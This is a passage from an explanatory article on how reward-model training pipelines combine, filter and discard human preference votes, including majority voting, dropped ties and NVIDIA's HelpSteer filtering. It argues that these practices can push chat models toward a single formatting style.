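If the project collects one vote per pair, about 60 per cent of the labels favour the guide. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is then $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, which correctly predicts that 60 per cent of raters will choose it. If the project collects five votes per pair and keeps the majority verdict, the guide wins whenever three, four or five raters choose it:

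$$P(\text{guide wins}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

Now 68 per cent of the labels favour the guide, and the gap is $\log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77$.

| Raters per pair | Labels that favour the guide | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.71 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.85 |

Raters are split 60/40 in every row, but the reward gap between the two responses grows as the project pays for more raters per pair. With 101 raters per pair, the gap is well above the 2.2 that single votes would produce if raters were split 90/10.

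Whether majority voting is a mistake depends on why the raters split. If they all had the same user in mind and each had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority's choice is the better response, and confidence in it should grow as raters are added. If 40 per cent of them had a different user in mind, the reward model should learn the split. The votes look identical in both cases. Either way, a model trained on majority labels predicts what the majority of a group will choose, although the Bradley-Terry formula is supposed to predict what one rater will choose.

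The table assumes new raters for each pair. If the same five kettle raters judged all the pairs and each rater's imagined user never changed, the guide would win every time by three votes to two, and the labels would not reflect the other two raters' preferences at all. Real projects fall in between, because a rater typically judges many pairs but not all of them.

A recent study of 39 datasets of human labels seems to point the other way. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting tends to be underconfident, while methods such as Dawid and Skene's are overconfident. The bleach example shows how majority voting can be underconfident about a fact. If a project uses the winner's share of the vote as its confidence, a three-to-two vote gives 60 per cent. But if each rater is right 80 per cent of the time and either response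 is equally likely to be the faulty one, a three-to-two majority is right 80 per cent of the time.

That comparison requires a correct answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual measure of calibration is ill-defined when raters genuinely disagree, because no single label is correct. Its own measure compares a model's confidence with a label drawn at random from the raters' votes. By that standard, a reward model that predicts 68 per cent for a 60/40 split is overconfident by eight points.

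### What an average keeps

An average reflects how strongly raters felt, which a majority vote ignores, but it cannot distinguish a mild consensus from a sharp split. Five votes of −1 average to −1, and so do three votes of −3 and two of +2. Both groups therefore get the label "A is slightly better", which no rater in the second group chose.

Some reward models learn to predict scores for single responses, such as the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2, by minimising the squared difference between the model's score and the rater's. It might seem that training such a model on every rater's score would preserve the disagreement. Suppose that $n$ raters give a response scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ with average $\bar{s}$, and that the model outputs one score $r$. The total penalty is

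$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r - s_i)^2 = n(r - \bar{s})^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

The last term measures how much the raters disagreed, but it does not depend on $r$, so the model cannot change it. The penalty is smallest when $r$ equals the raters' average. The ideal score is therefore 3 both for a response that every rater scores 3 and for one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

### How often projects take a majority

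Kunilovskaya and colleagues also recorded how language researchers resolved disagreement in the annotation tasks they surveyed. Majority voting was the reported method in 14.1 per cent of tasks from 2018 to 2021 and 12.0 per cent from 2022 to 2025. It was by far the most common method named, accounting for about half of the more recent tasks for which a paper named one. Only 14 tasks in the whole period, or 0.5 per cent, kept the raters' votes as a distribution.

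The survey found no explicit method for about 76 per cent of tasks. This group includes tasks with one rater per item, tasks where researchers averaged the scores, and tasks whose papers didn't report a method, so the true share of majority voting could be considerably higher. The data on the method, which a language model extracted, also agreed only moderately with human readings (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.54).

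Most of these tasks were unrelated to training chat models, but Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting across raters as standard practice for reward models.

### Reward models trained on every vote

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, suggests that combining judgements about values makes models overconfident on exactly the inputs where confidence is least justified. Its evidence covers one dataset and one family of text classifiers, so it offers this only as a hypothesis for reward models. If the hypothesis is correct, an obvious remedy is to train reward models on every vote rather than on the combined label.

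Zhang and colleagues had already run a more direct test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, in two ways. One version learned from a single combined label per pair. The other treated each rater's label as a separate training example. They then tested the models on 500 pairs per dataset that they had held back from training, and grouped these pairs by how the raters had voted:

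- On agreed pairs, no rater rejected the response that most raters chose.
- On tied pairs, most raters declared a tie.
- On divided pairs, raters chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference.
- On strongly divided pairs, a subset of the divided ones, some raters significantly preferred each response. These made up 11 per cent of MultiPref and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2.

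A reward model that captured annotator disagreement would score the two responses far apart on agreed pairs and close together on tied and divided pairs. The middle columns below give the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher, where 0.5 means no preference.

| Dataset | Labels used in training | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | Detecting strongly divided pairs |
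|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Combined | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| MultiPref | Every vote | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2 | Combined | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | Every vote | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the scores a model gave two responses was much the same on divided pairs as on agreed pairs, whichever labels they used for training. For example, a model trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on tied pairs, 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on strongly divided ones. The gap was somewhat smaller when raters disagreed than when they agreed, but it was wider where the disagreement was stronger.

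The last column of the table shows how well a small gap predicts that raters will split. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group, so guessing would score 0.5. All four models scored slightly below that, as did both versions of the model that predicts scores. The shortfall is too small to mean much, because 500 test pairs would contain only about 55 to 75 strongly divided ones. But a developer who used small gaps to find strongly divided pairs would do no better than picking at random.

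Training on every vote did not fix the problem. It made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive, as the 60/40 calculation predicts, but on agreed pairs as well as disputed ones. On MultiPref, the average probability for agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The models seem to have learned that raters often disagree without learning which pairs they disagree on. The extra votes also did not help the models predict individual verdicts. On MultiPref, accuracy against all raters' labels was 66.3 per cent with combined labels and 64.8 per cent with every vote. On HelpSteer2, it was almost unchanged.

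This is puzzling at first, since a Bradley-Terry model can represent an even split by giving both responses the same score. A likely reason is that similar scores are easy to learn for responses that look alike, as in many ties, probably, whereas raters often split over responses that look very different, such as a page of headings and two plain sentences. To score those equally, the model must predict from the text that their merits balance for the particular request, after training on only a handful of votes per pair. More data or a larger model might help. Zhang and colleagues also tested two larger published reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and again found decisive scores on divided pairs, but they did not retrain either on individual votes.

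So keeping every vote is necessary if a reward model is to learn about disagreement, but a model with one score per response may still fail to use them. (Models that predict a spread of scores did better on the detection test.)

### More than one acceptable answer

A majority label also doesn't show whether the losing response was any good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to locally sensitive questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three participants saw the same three responses, each from a different language model. They marked each response as acceptable or not, without having to pick a winner, and briefly explained why.

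On 85 of the prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A pipeline that kept only the most accepted response would have discarded the others. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business communication.

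The 79 per cent figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted responses. A majority was only two of three raters, and when Chua and colleagues required all three to accept a response, the share of prompts with several such responses fell to 21.5 per cent.

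The team looked for signs of indiscriminate approval. Participants who accepted more responses were no more likely to accept unpopular ones, and the written explanations for some discarded responses were coherent. But a correlation across 20 people is weak evidence, and the explanations are selected examples.

Picking a winner for each prompt also exaggerated the differences between responses. The first response won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although each had majority support on 73 to 80 prompts. Part of the first response's lead may come from how the analysis broke ties, since responses tied for most accepted on 44 prompts.

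Chua and colleagues chose Malaysia because they expected several views to be legitimate there, and they do not claim that their participants represent the country. They also measured acceptability rather than preference, and a rater can find both kettle responses acceptable and still have a good reason to prefer one. The study gives an example of information that a winner-only label cannot hold, since the label is the same whether most people or hardly anyone would have found the losing response acceptable.

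### Five ways to combine toxicity ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared how different methods of handling disagreement affect finished chat models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses, most of which had about three raters each. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filters. Raters used five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, and they disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

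For the comparison, the team used only the toxicity ratings, which they prepared in five ways. They trained seven language models on each version with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a chat model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' outputs for toxicity. A more negative number in the table means a larger reduction in toxicity compared with the same models before this training.

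| How the team handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Majority voting did little better than using only one rater.

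The methods used different amounts of training data, which makes some of these comparisons hard to interpret. The first version had 5,475 ratings, while averaging left at most one label for each of the 1,761 responses. If raters fully agreed on the toxicity of about 15 per cent of responses, the last version had only around 260 responses, so its poor result may reflect a lack of data.

Averaging and majority voting make a fairer comparison, because both produce at most one label per response. If two raters give a response 1 for toxicity and the third gives it 5, the majority label is 1 and the rounded average is 2, so the average retains a little of the third rater's concern. Ali and colleagues also found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity more than training on ratings collapsed to two options (−0.242 against −0.198), which again suggests that strength of opinion is useful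 in training.

The experiment measured only toxicity, which is an unusual outcome because nearly everyone wants less of it. It did not test whether keeping disagreement made the models more helpful, or whether outvoted raters liked the results better. There is no similar agreement about whether more or fewer headings and bullets are better, so the 53 per cent figure should not be applied to disputes about layout.

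### When the chat model can give only one reply

A developer might argue that losing this disagreement doesn't matter, because someone who asks how to descale a kettle gets one reply and the training data need only identify the best one. This argument has some merit. If the request contains no clue about the user and the product cannot find out more, the response that suits most users is a sensible default. There is also a strong case that majority rule is a fair procedure. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

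But the reward model also scores responses that raters haven't seen, and developers often combine those scores with other goals. Suppose a company building a voice assistant takes an existing reward model and adds 0.6 points to any response without headings or bullets. If the model learned from single votes, the guide leads by 0.41, so the bonus puts the plain sentences ahead. If it learned from majorities of five, the guide leads by 0.77 and still wins. Whether the adjustment works therefore depends on how many raters the original project hired for each pair.

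A split vote can also be a reason to look for a third response. Suppose someone writes a short set of spoken-style steps that readers find nearly as good as the guide and listeners find much better. If 60 per cent of raters pictured a reader, the steps would lose to the guide whether the project kept every vote or only the majority's. But with the individual votes, a developer can see that a large minority voted against the guide and investigate why, which a label recording only the winner gives no reason to do.

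In other cases, the best single reply is a question to the user, but automated evaluation can penalize this. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a test in which a language model judges chatbots' answers to real requests. In six cases where the request was underspecified, one of the chatbots asked for clarification instead of answering. The judge marked it as the loser in five of them. Six cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show how a chatbot can lose for asking what the user wants instead of guessing.

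## Forced choices, trimmed votes and discarded pairs

Standard training requires a winner and a loser for every preference pair, so projects either don't let raters mark ties or discard the ties they mark. When raters disagree about the winner, projects often trim the most divergent votes and drop pairs that remain too divided.

### What a tie can mean

A rater who declares a tie may be making any of four judgements, each of which calls for a different response from the project.

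| Meaning | Example with the kettle | What the project could do |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | The responses differ by one word | Teach the reward model to score them alike |
| Equally bad | Both recommend bleach | Score both low |
| Unsure | The rater doesn't know whether vinegar damages the kettle | Ask someone who knows |
| Depends on the user | The guide suits a reader and the plain sentences suit a listener | Record which response suits whom |

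A rater who means "it depends" may hold two firm preferences, and a tie records neither of them.

People often declare ties when they can. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own requests. *TODO* (2024) counted ties in 29.4 per cent of one published set of these votes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of three other Arena datasets. Arena rankings normally treat a tie as a sign that the two models are equally good, but ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. They were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest requests and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, as judged by GPT-4.1. Two models can easily give the same correct answer to such requests.

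*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a stronger link between ties and closeness. Across pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, tie rates were higher where the two models' win rates were closer (a correlation of −0.575). The studies may be compatible, because a pattern that is clear in averages over hundreds of votes can be of little use for predicting a single comparison.

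Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so few of their ties should mean "it depends on the user". Paid raters have to guess who is asking, so a larger share of their ties probably means this.

### Why NVIDIA banned ties

Wang and colleagues left "equally good" off the voting scale for HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage raters from staying neutral and to make them look harder at small differences.

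Raters could mark a pair as invalid, but only if both responses were very bad. In NVIDIA's example, both give the wrong time in Singapore. Because raters had to favour the shorter of two otherwise equal responses, some ties entered the data as a slight preference for brevity. Some raters still wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal, but NVIDIA removed these comments when it left out justifications that did not name a better response.

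The ban did draw out preferences that separate scores had missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined votes still favoured one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. The rule about shorter answers could have produced some of these preferences.

There is also some evidence that raters who declare many ties are less reliable. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts compare Chinese paintings and allowed ties. The experts' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7 per cent, and those with higher rates agreed less with their group's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

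They do not report how strong this relationship was, and with only 15 experts, one or two people could easily distort it. An expert who declares many ties also provides fewer decisive comparisons for a ranking, so the ranking may be less accurate even if every tie was sincere. Judging a painting also doesn't require guessing who asked for it, so the finding is little evidence about ties declared because the better answer depends on the user.

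### From raw votes to a label

To limit the effect of outliers, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest votes on each pair, then rounded their average. They dropped 10 per cent of pairs because those three votes spanned more than two points, and 22 per cent of the rest because the average rounded to zero.

About 7,100 pairs remained, roughly seven in ten. The team reasoned that nobody can confidently estimate the true preference when votes are far apart, and that an average near zero signals low confidence and could add noise to training.

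Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, rose at each stage.

| Votes included | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, without widely split pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs that round to zero | 0.878 |

The procedure would produce a high final kappa even if the raters had voted at random, although Wang and colleagues take that figure as a sign of good reliability. If three raters each picked one of the six verdicts by rolling a die, their kappa would be zero. About 28 per cent of pairs would still pass the limit on spread, and kappa among those would be 0.83. Dropping the pairs that round to zero would raise it to 0.86. NVIDIA's raters were clearly not voting at random, since 90 per cent of their pairs passed, but the best evidence of their reliability is the kappa of 0.489 from before any pairs were removed.

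For HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, Wang and colleagues kept the same procedure and reported a kappa of 0.890. They said they dropped widely split pairs because the task was "overly subjective" or raters had missed something important. The filter therefore removes subjective disagreement, which may be legitimate, along with rater mistakes.

Other projects also drop pairs on which annotators reach no consensus. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers images, video and audio as well as text, removed 15 per cent of its samples for this reason.

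### What happens to the kettle votes

The five kettle votes were −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The three closest, −2, −2 and −1, average −1.67, which rounds to −2. The label is therefore "A is better", so a three-to-two split enters training as a preference for the guide, with no sign of the two opposing votes. NVIDIA's best reward model weights pairs by strength of preference, so this pair counts twice as much as one labelled "slightly better".

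A pair with votes of −1, −1 and +1 has an average of −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the procedure drops the pair. Two of the three raters prefer A, a larger majority than in the kettle example, and nobody feels strongly. The procedure therefore discards this pair even though it kept the kettle pair, on which the raters were more divided.

The number of raters also matters. If NVIDIA had hired only some of the five kettle raters, the pair would usually have been dropped.

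| Raters hired | Possible groups | Groups for which the pair is kept | Label when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five | 10 | 1 | −2 |
| Four of the five | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The limit on spread can never remove a pair with five votes, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of zero, and three votes on one side can't span more than two points. Extra raters here make it more likely that a divided pair enters training looking like an agreed one, although they would normally give a project a better view of how divided people are.

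### Which pairs survive

With exactly three votes, a pair enters training only if all three raters chose the same winner, because any two-to-one split either spans more than two points or rounds to zero.

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible raters prefer A, and three of them vote independently. The pair survives with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$.

| Raters who prefer A | Pairs that survive | Surviving pairs labelled as a win for A |
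|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

Differences that raters readily agree on are therefore over-represented. If a dataset begins with equal numbers of 60/40 and 90/10 pairs, the 60/40 pairs make up only about 28 per cent of those that remain. The remaining pairs also make opinion look more one-sided than it is. A 60/40 split produces a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41 if every vote counts separately, but 1.22 after this filter, exactly three times as much.

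The guidelines make this more likely to affect matters of taste. NVIDIA told raters to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or "a matter of personal preference". If three raters follow that instruction and their tastes differ, their votes mix −1 and +1, and the average always rounds to zero.

Differences that are easy to notice do not necessarily survive filtering. Annotators can see that a response is longer or has a list more easily than they can find a factual error, but they may still disagree about whether the length or the list is an improvement. Length and format were among the most common differences that Zhang and colleagues found in diverging pairs. The study did not code agreed pairs, but if these differences are less common there, filtering removes them disproportionately.

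NVIDIA's analysis of justifications has the opposite gap, because it covers only pairs that survived filtering. A language model classified 61.4 per cent of the justifications as discussing correctness or completeness and 23.6 per cent as discussing verbosity. This suggests that preferences in the surviving pairs are not mainly about length, but it doesn't show whether filtering made length more or less prominent. A researcher could partly test this by comparing pairs labelled zero in HelpSteer3-Preference with the rest, to see how much the two responses in each pair differ in length and number of list items.

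Discarding declared ties also changes the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues found that ties in the Arena were more common on easy and objective requests. If the same is true elsewhere, dropping ties leaves a larger share of harder and more subjective requests.

### Experiments on filtering

The most direct evidence for NVIDIA's filter comes from the company's own experiment, in which Wang and colleagues retrained their reward model with the widely split pairs put back, and then with all the votes instead of the three closest. They tested each version on *RewardBench* (2024), where a model must score the better of two responses higher.

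| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |
| Widely split pairs put back | 97.8 | 84.2 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
| All votes used as well | 98.6 | 82.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 92.3 |

Putting the split pairs back lowered the overall score by one point. The score fell most on reasoning, which consists of maths and coding problems with correct answers, and hardly changed on ordinary chat. This is consistent with some of the widely split pairs containing mistakes.

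The differences are small, and the team used scores on the same test to choose which version of each model to report. RewardBench is also poorly suited to detecting harm, because its pairs are meant to have a clear winner. One group of 100 pairs, for example, matches responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. By 2025 NVIDIA had stopped using the test, partly because correct and incorrect maths answers were laid out differently. The team also never put back the pairs that rounded to zero in the experiment.

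*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides better evidence that some labels are simply wrong. It used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People who checked these decisions agreed with 86 per cent of the labels kept and 92 per cent of those reversed. When one older reward model did the filtering, the figures were 69 and 57 per cent. However, people who check labels with the most common kind of user in mind would also approve of reversing a label that was right for someone else.

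Another reason to filter is that slight preferences may be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict because participants repeated few of their "slightly better" verdicts. This is reasonable for a test that needs reliable answers, but it does not show how the models handle close calls.

Filtering can also be too strict. Keeping only unanimous responses gave the weakest result in Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment, but it left far less training data.

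Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of data fixed. They simulated raters using a large reward model's scores and treated a tie as half a win for each response. The penalty for a tied pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. They first compared forced choices with labels that could also be "same". Allowing "same" raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7 to 80.2 per cent for a small Llama model and from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent for a small Gemma model.

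In a second experiment, they varied the share of ties among about 33,000 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the clear verdicts with ties raised accuracy by about a point on held-out pairs from the same source. On RewardBench, the results for different shares of ties were mixed. (Training only on ties failed, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score.)

The ties had a much larger effect on confidence. A model that always predicts 50 per cent has an average penalty of 0.69. Without ties, the Llama model's penalty was 1.04 and the Gemma model's was 6.48. Both picked the right winner more than 92 per cent of the time, but they were so overconfident that their probabilities scored worse than a constant 50 per cent. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the penalties fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

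When forced to choose between two equal responses, these simulated raters effectively picked at random, without taking users into account. NVIDIA's raters, by contrast, had instructions to pick the shorter one.

### Llama 3 and near-equal pairs

Meta discarded close calls when it trained Llama 3, released in 2024. Raters could call a response significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. For Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Meta used only pairs rated at the first two levels and discarded those with similar responses, according to a passage from its report quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues add that Meta treated the two remaining levels as the same. Meta's practice may have changed since 2024.

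Chen and colleagues tested whether near-equal pairs should be discarded. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They ran a similar test on summaries.

Models trained with ordinary DPO got worse when the tied pairs were added with the slightly higher-scoring version marked as the winner. This supports Meta's decision, given the method it was using. But models trained only on clear pairs did not learn to recognise ties. They usually gave one version in a new tied pair a probability close to 100 per cent of being preferred, although the two were almost equally good.

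### Models that allow ties

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older formulas that include ties as a possible outcome. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is too small to matter to them. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, and $\alpha$ is the threshold for noticing a difference, then

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}} \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d+\alpha}}$$

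and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With a threshold of zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between the two possible winners and sets the chance of a tie at

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}$$

where a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common. Chen and colleagues chose settings under which equally good responses tie half the time ($\alpha = 1.1$ and $\nu = 1$). The table shows the predicted percentages for A winning, a tie and B winning.

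| Score gap in favour of A | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 / 50 / 25 | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 2 | 71 / 25 / 4 | 53 / 39 / 7 |
| 4 | 95 / 5 / 1 | 78 / 21 / 1 |

During training, a clear win pushes the two scores apart and a tie pulls them together. With either formula, Chen and colleagues could add the tied pairs without making the translations or summaries worse. The models also became better at recognising ties. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, the best model trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87 per cent of new clear pairs but 33 per cent of new ties. The version trained with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula identified 75 per cent of the clear pairs and 72 per cent of the ties.

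Researchers disagree about whether reward models need these formulas. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to capture the overall direction of people's preferences, so counting a tie as half a win each way is enough and avoids an extra setting to tune. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) counters that a model without ties biases the measured strength of preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) goes further and fits the whole scale of verdicts, from a strong preference for one response, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other.

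None of this solves the kettle problem. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models treat a small score gap as a sign that people can't see much difference and should often declare a tie. The kettle raters saw a large difference but disagreed about which response was better. If half of all raters strongly prefer the guide and the other half the plain sentences, the best score gap is zero, and with Chen and colleagues' settings both formulas would wrongly predict ties half the time. Lowering the setting would fix that pair but make predictions worse for pairs that really are equal, because one setting applies to the whole dataset.

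### A test with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, added a test of ties. The test's 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without scoring any correct answer much higher than another.

The score combines both requirements. Suppose a model gives red 3 points, green 2.5, blue 2 and brown −1. All three rainbow colours beat brown, and the smallest gap between a right answer and brown (3 points) is larger than the gap between the best and worst right answers (1 point), so the model passes. If red had scored 8, the model would still rank every right answer above brown, but it would fail because the gap between red and blue (6 points) would be larger than the gap between blue and brown (3 points). A chat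 model trained on those scores could learn to say "red" every time.

A reward model that does well on the other tests may do less well on ties. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' ranking but scored 81.2 on ties, where the best models scored about 90.

The test that includes the rainbow question covers only ties between equally good answers. It has no prompts like the kettle question, where each response is clearly better for a different person. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded all 102 of the test's prompts because they did not fit its evaluation method, and used the remaining 1,763.

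## From filtered labels to one formatting style

All four practices favour verdicts that raters can agree on. One suspected result is a house style, meaning a default length and layout that a chat model uses whatever the user's situation. The argument for this has five steps:

1. People want different formats, depending on who they are and where the answer will appear.
2. Preference labels don't record the user or the setting.
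3. The pipeline keeps the most common format preference, or the one that raters agree on best.
4. The reward model applies that preference to every request.
5. Training the chat model exaggerates it.

If one of these steps fails, chat models could still have a house style, but the four practices would not explain it well.

### Do people want different formats?

Length and layout were among the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences*. Raters disagreed about when to use headings and lists and how to structure them. People who listen to answers want shorter ones than people who read them do.

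One objection is that most people like lists, so a chat model that writes them is giving its users what they want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as a list in place of prose. For layout, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models chose the version with the list 89.5 per cent of the time, and the human majority chose it about as often. After the reward models were retrained to favour lists less, their choices matched people's slightly less often.

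The human figure itself comes from majority voting. If three raters each had an 80 per cent chance of preferring lists, the majority would prefer them about 90 per cent of the time. The instructions also asked participants to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made them care about it more than usual.

Votes from ordinary chats suggest a weaker preference for layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and Markdown to the Bradley-Terry formula for Chatbot Arena votes, giving each style feature its own coefficient alongside the models' scores.

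| Style feature | Coefficient | Coefficient without adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer would win 56 per cent of votes between otherwise equal models, and a response whose list count is one unit higher would win 51 per cent. These effects are small, but after the adjustment GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

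The Arena figures are observational, so they can't fully separate style from quality. A longer answer, for example, may win because it explains more. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adds tone to the analysis, has the same limitation. The gap between 51 per cent in the Arena and about 90 per cent in the controlled pairs is less surprising given that Arena answers differ in many other ways, while the controlled pairs differed in little but layout.

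Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found similar tastes among users of the company's chat application. They tended to prefer longer responses and those with more formatting. A response that was 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) longer than its rival won 67 per cent of comparisons, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent. Most of these users were under 35, and 89 per cent had a college degree.

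Both arenas collected votes from people looking at a screen. Their results support lists and fuller answers as a default for readers, but they don't measure what people prefer when they hear the answer through a loudspeaker.

### What the words of a request reveal

A missing record of the setting matters less when the request itself makes the setting clear. "Write a text message to my landlord" rules out headings, and a reward model can learn this because the request is part of its input. The missing record matters more for requests like the kettle question, which leave the setting unclear. Language models classified about half of the requests in Malaviya and colleagues' collection as needing more context, although not all of that context would affect the layout.

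Recording the setting would also help little if every vote came from the same setting. Scale AI's application displays Markdown as formatted headings and bold text. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without this formatting and tended to rank lower. When Scale AI adjusted for Markdown, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. People reading the same answers in a program that shows Markdown as raw asterisks and hash signs might well prefer o3's plain text. But Scale AI has no votes from such people, so a reward model trained on its data couldn't learn whether their preferences differ.

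### Fewer lessons about layout, but more lopsided ones

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 preference pairs from a collection used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, the label favoured that response 65.5 per cent of the time. This is a clear lean towards lists, but the collection combines several datasets, and the figure doesn't show how the raters voted before any aggregation or filtering.

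Dropping disputed pairs makes raters' preferences look more one-sided. If raters prefer lists by 60 to 40 and each pair gets three votes, keeping only unanimous pairs leaves about 280 of every 1,000, and the list wins 216 of them, or 77%. Filtering could still weaken a house style in principle, because if raters often disagree about lists, it should leave fewer pairs from which to learn about them.

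*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a few examples can be enough to teach a reward model to prefer lists. The researchers took about 71,600 preference pairs, removed those containing lists or bold text, and added pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same response without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in the list.

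| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model chooses the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000 pairs) | 79.5% |

No other training examples contradicted the added pairs, because the team had removed every other example with a list. A real filtered dataset would still contain some pairs in which the list loses, such as the 64 in the example above. The experiment shows that reward models quickly learn a layout preference from consistent labels, but it didn't test how quickly they learn one when the labels are only mostly consistent.

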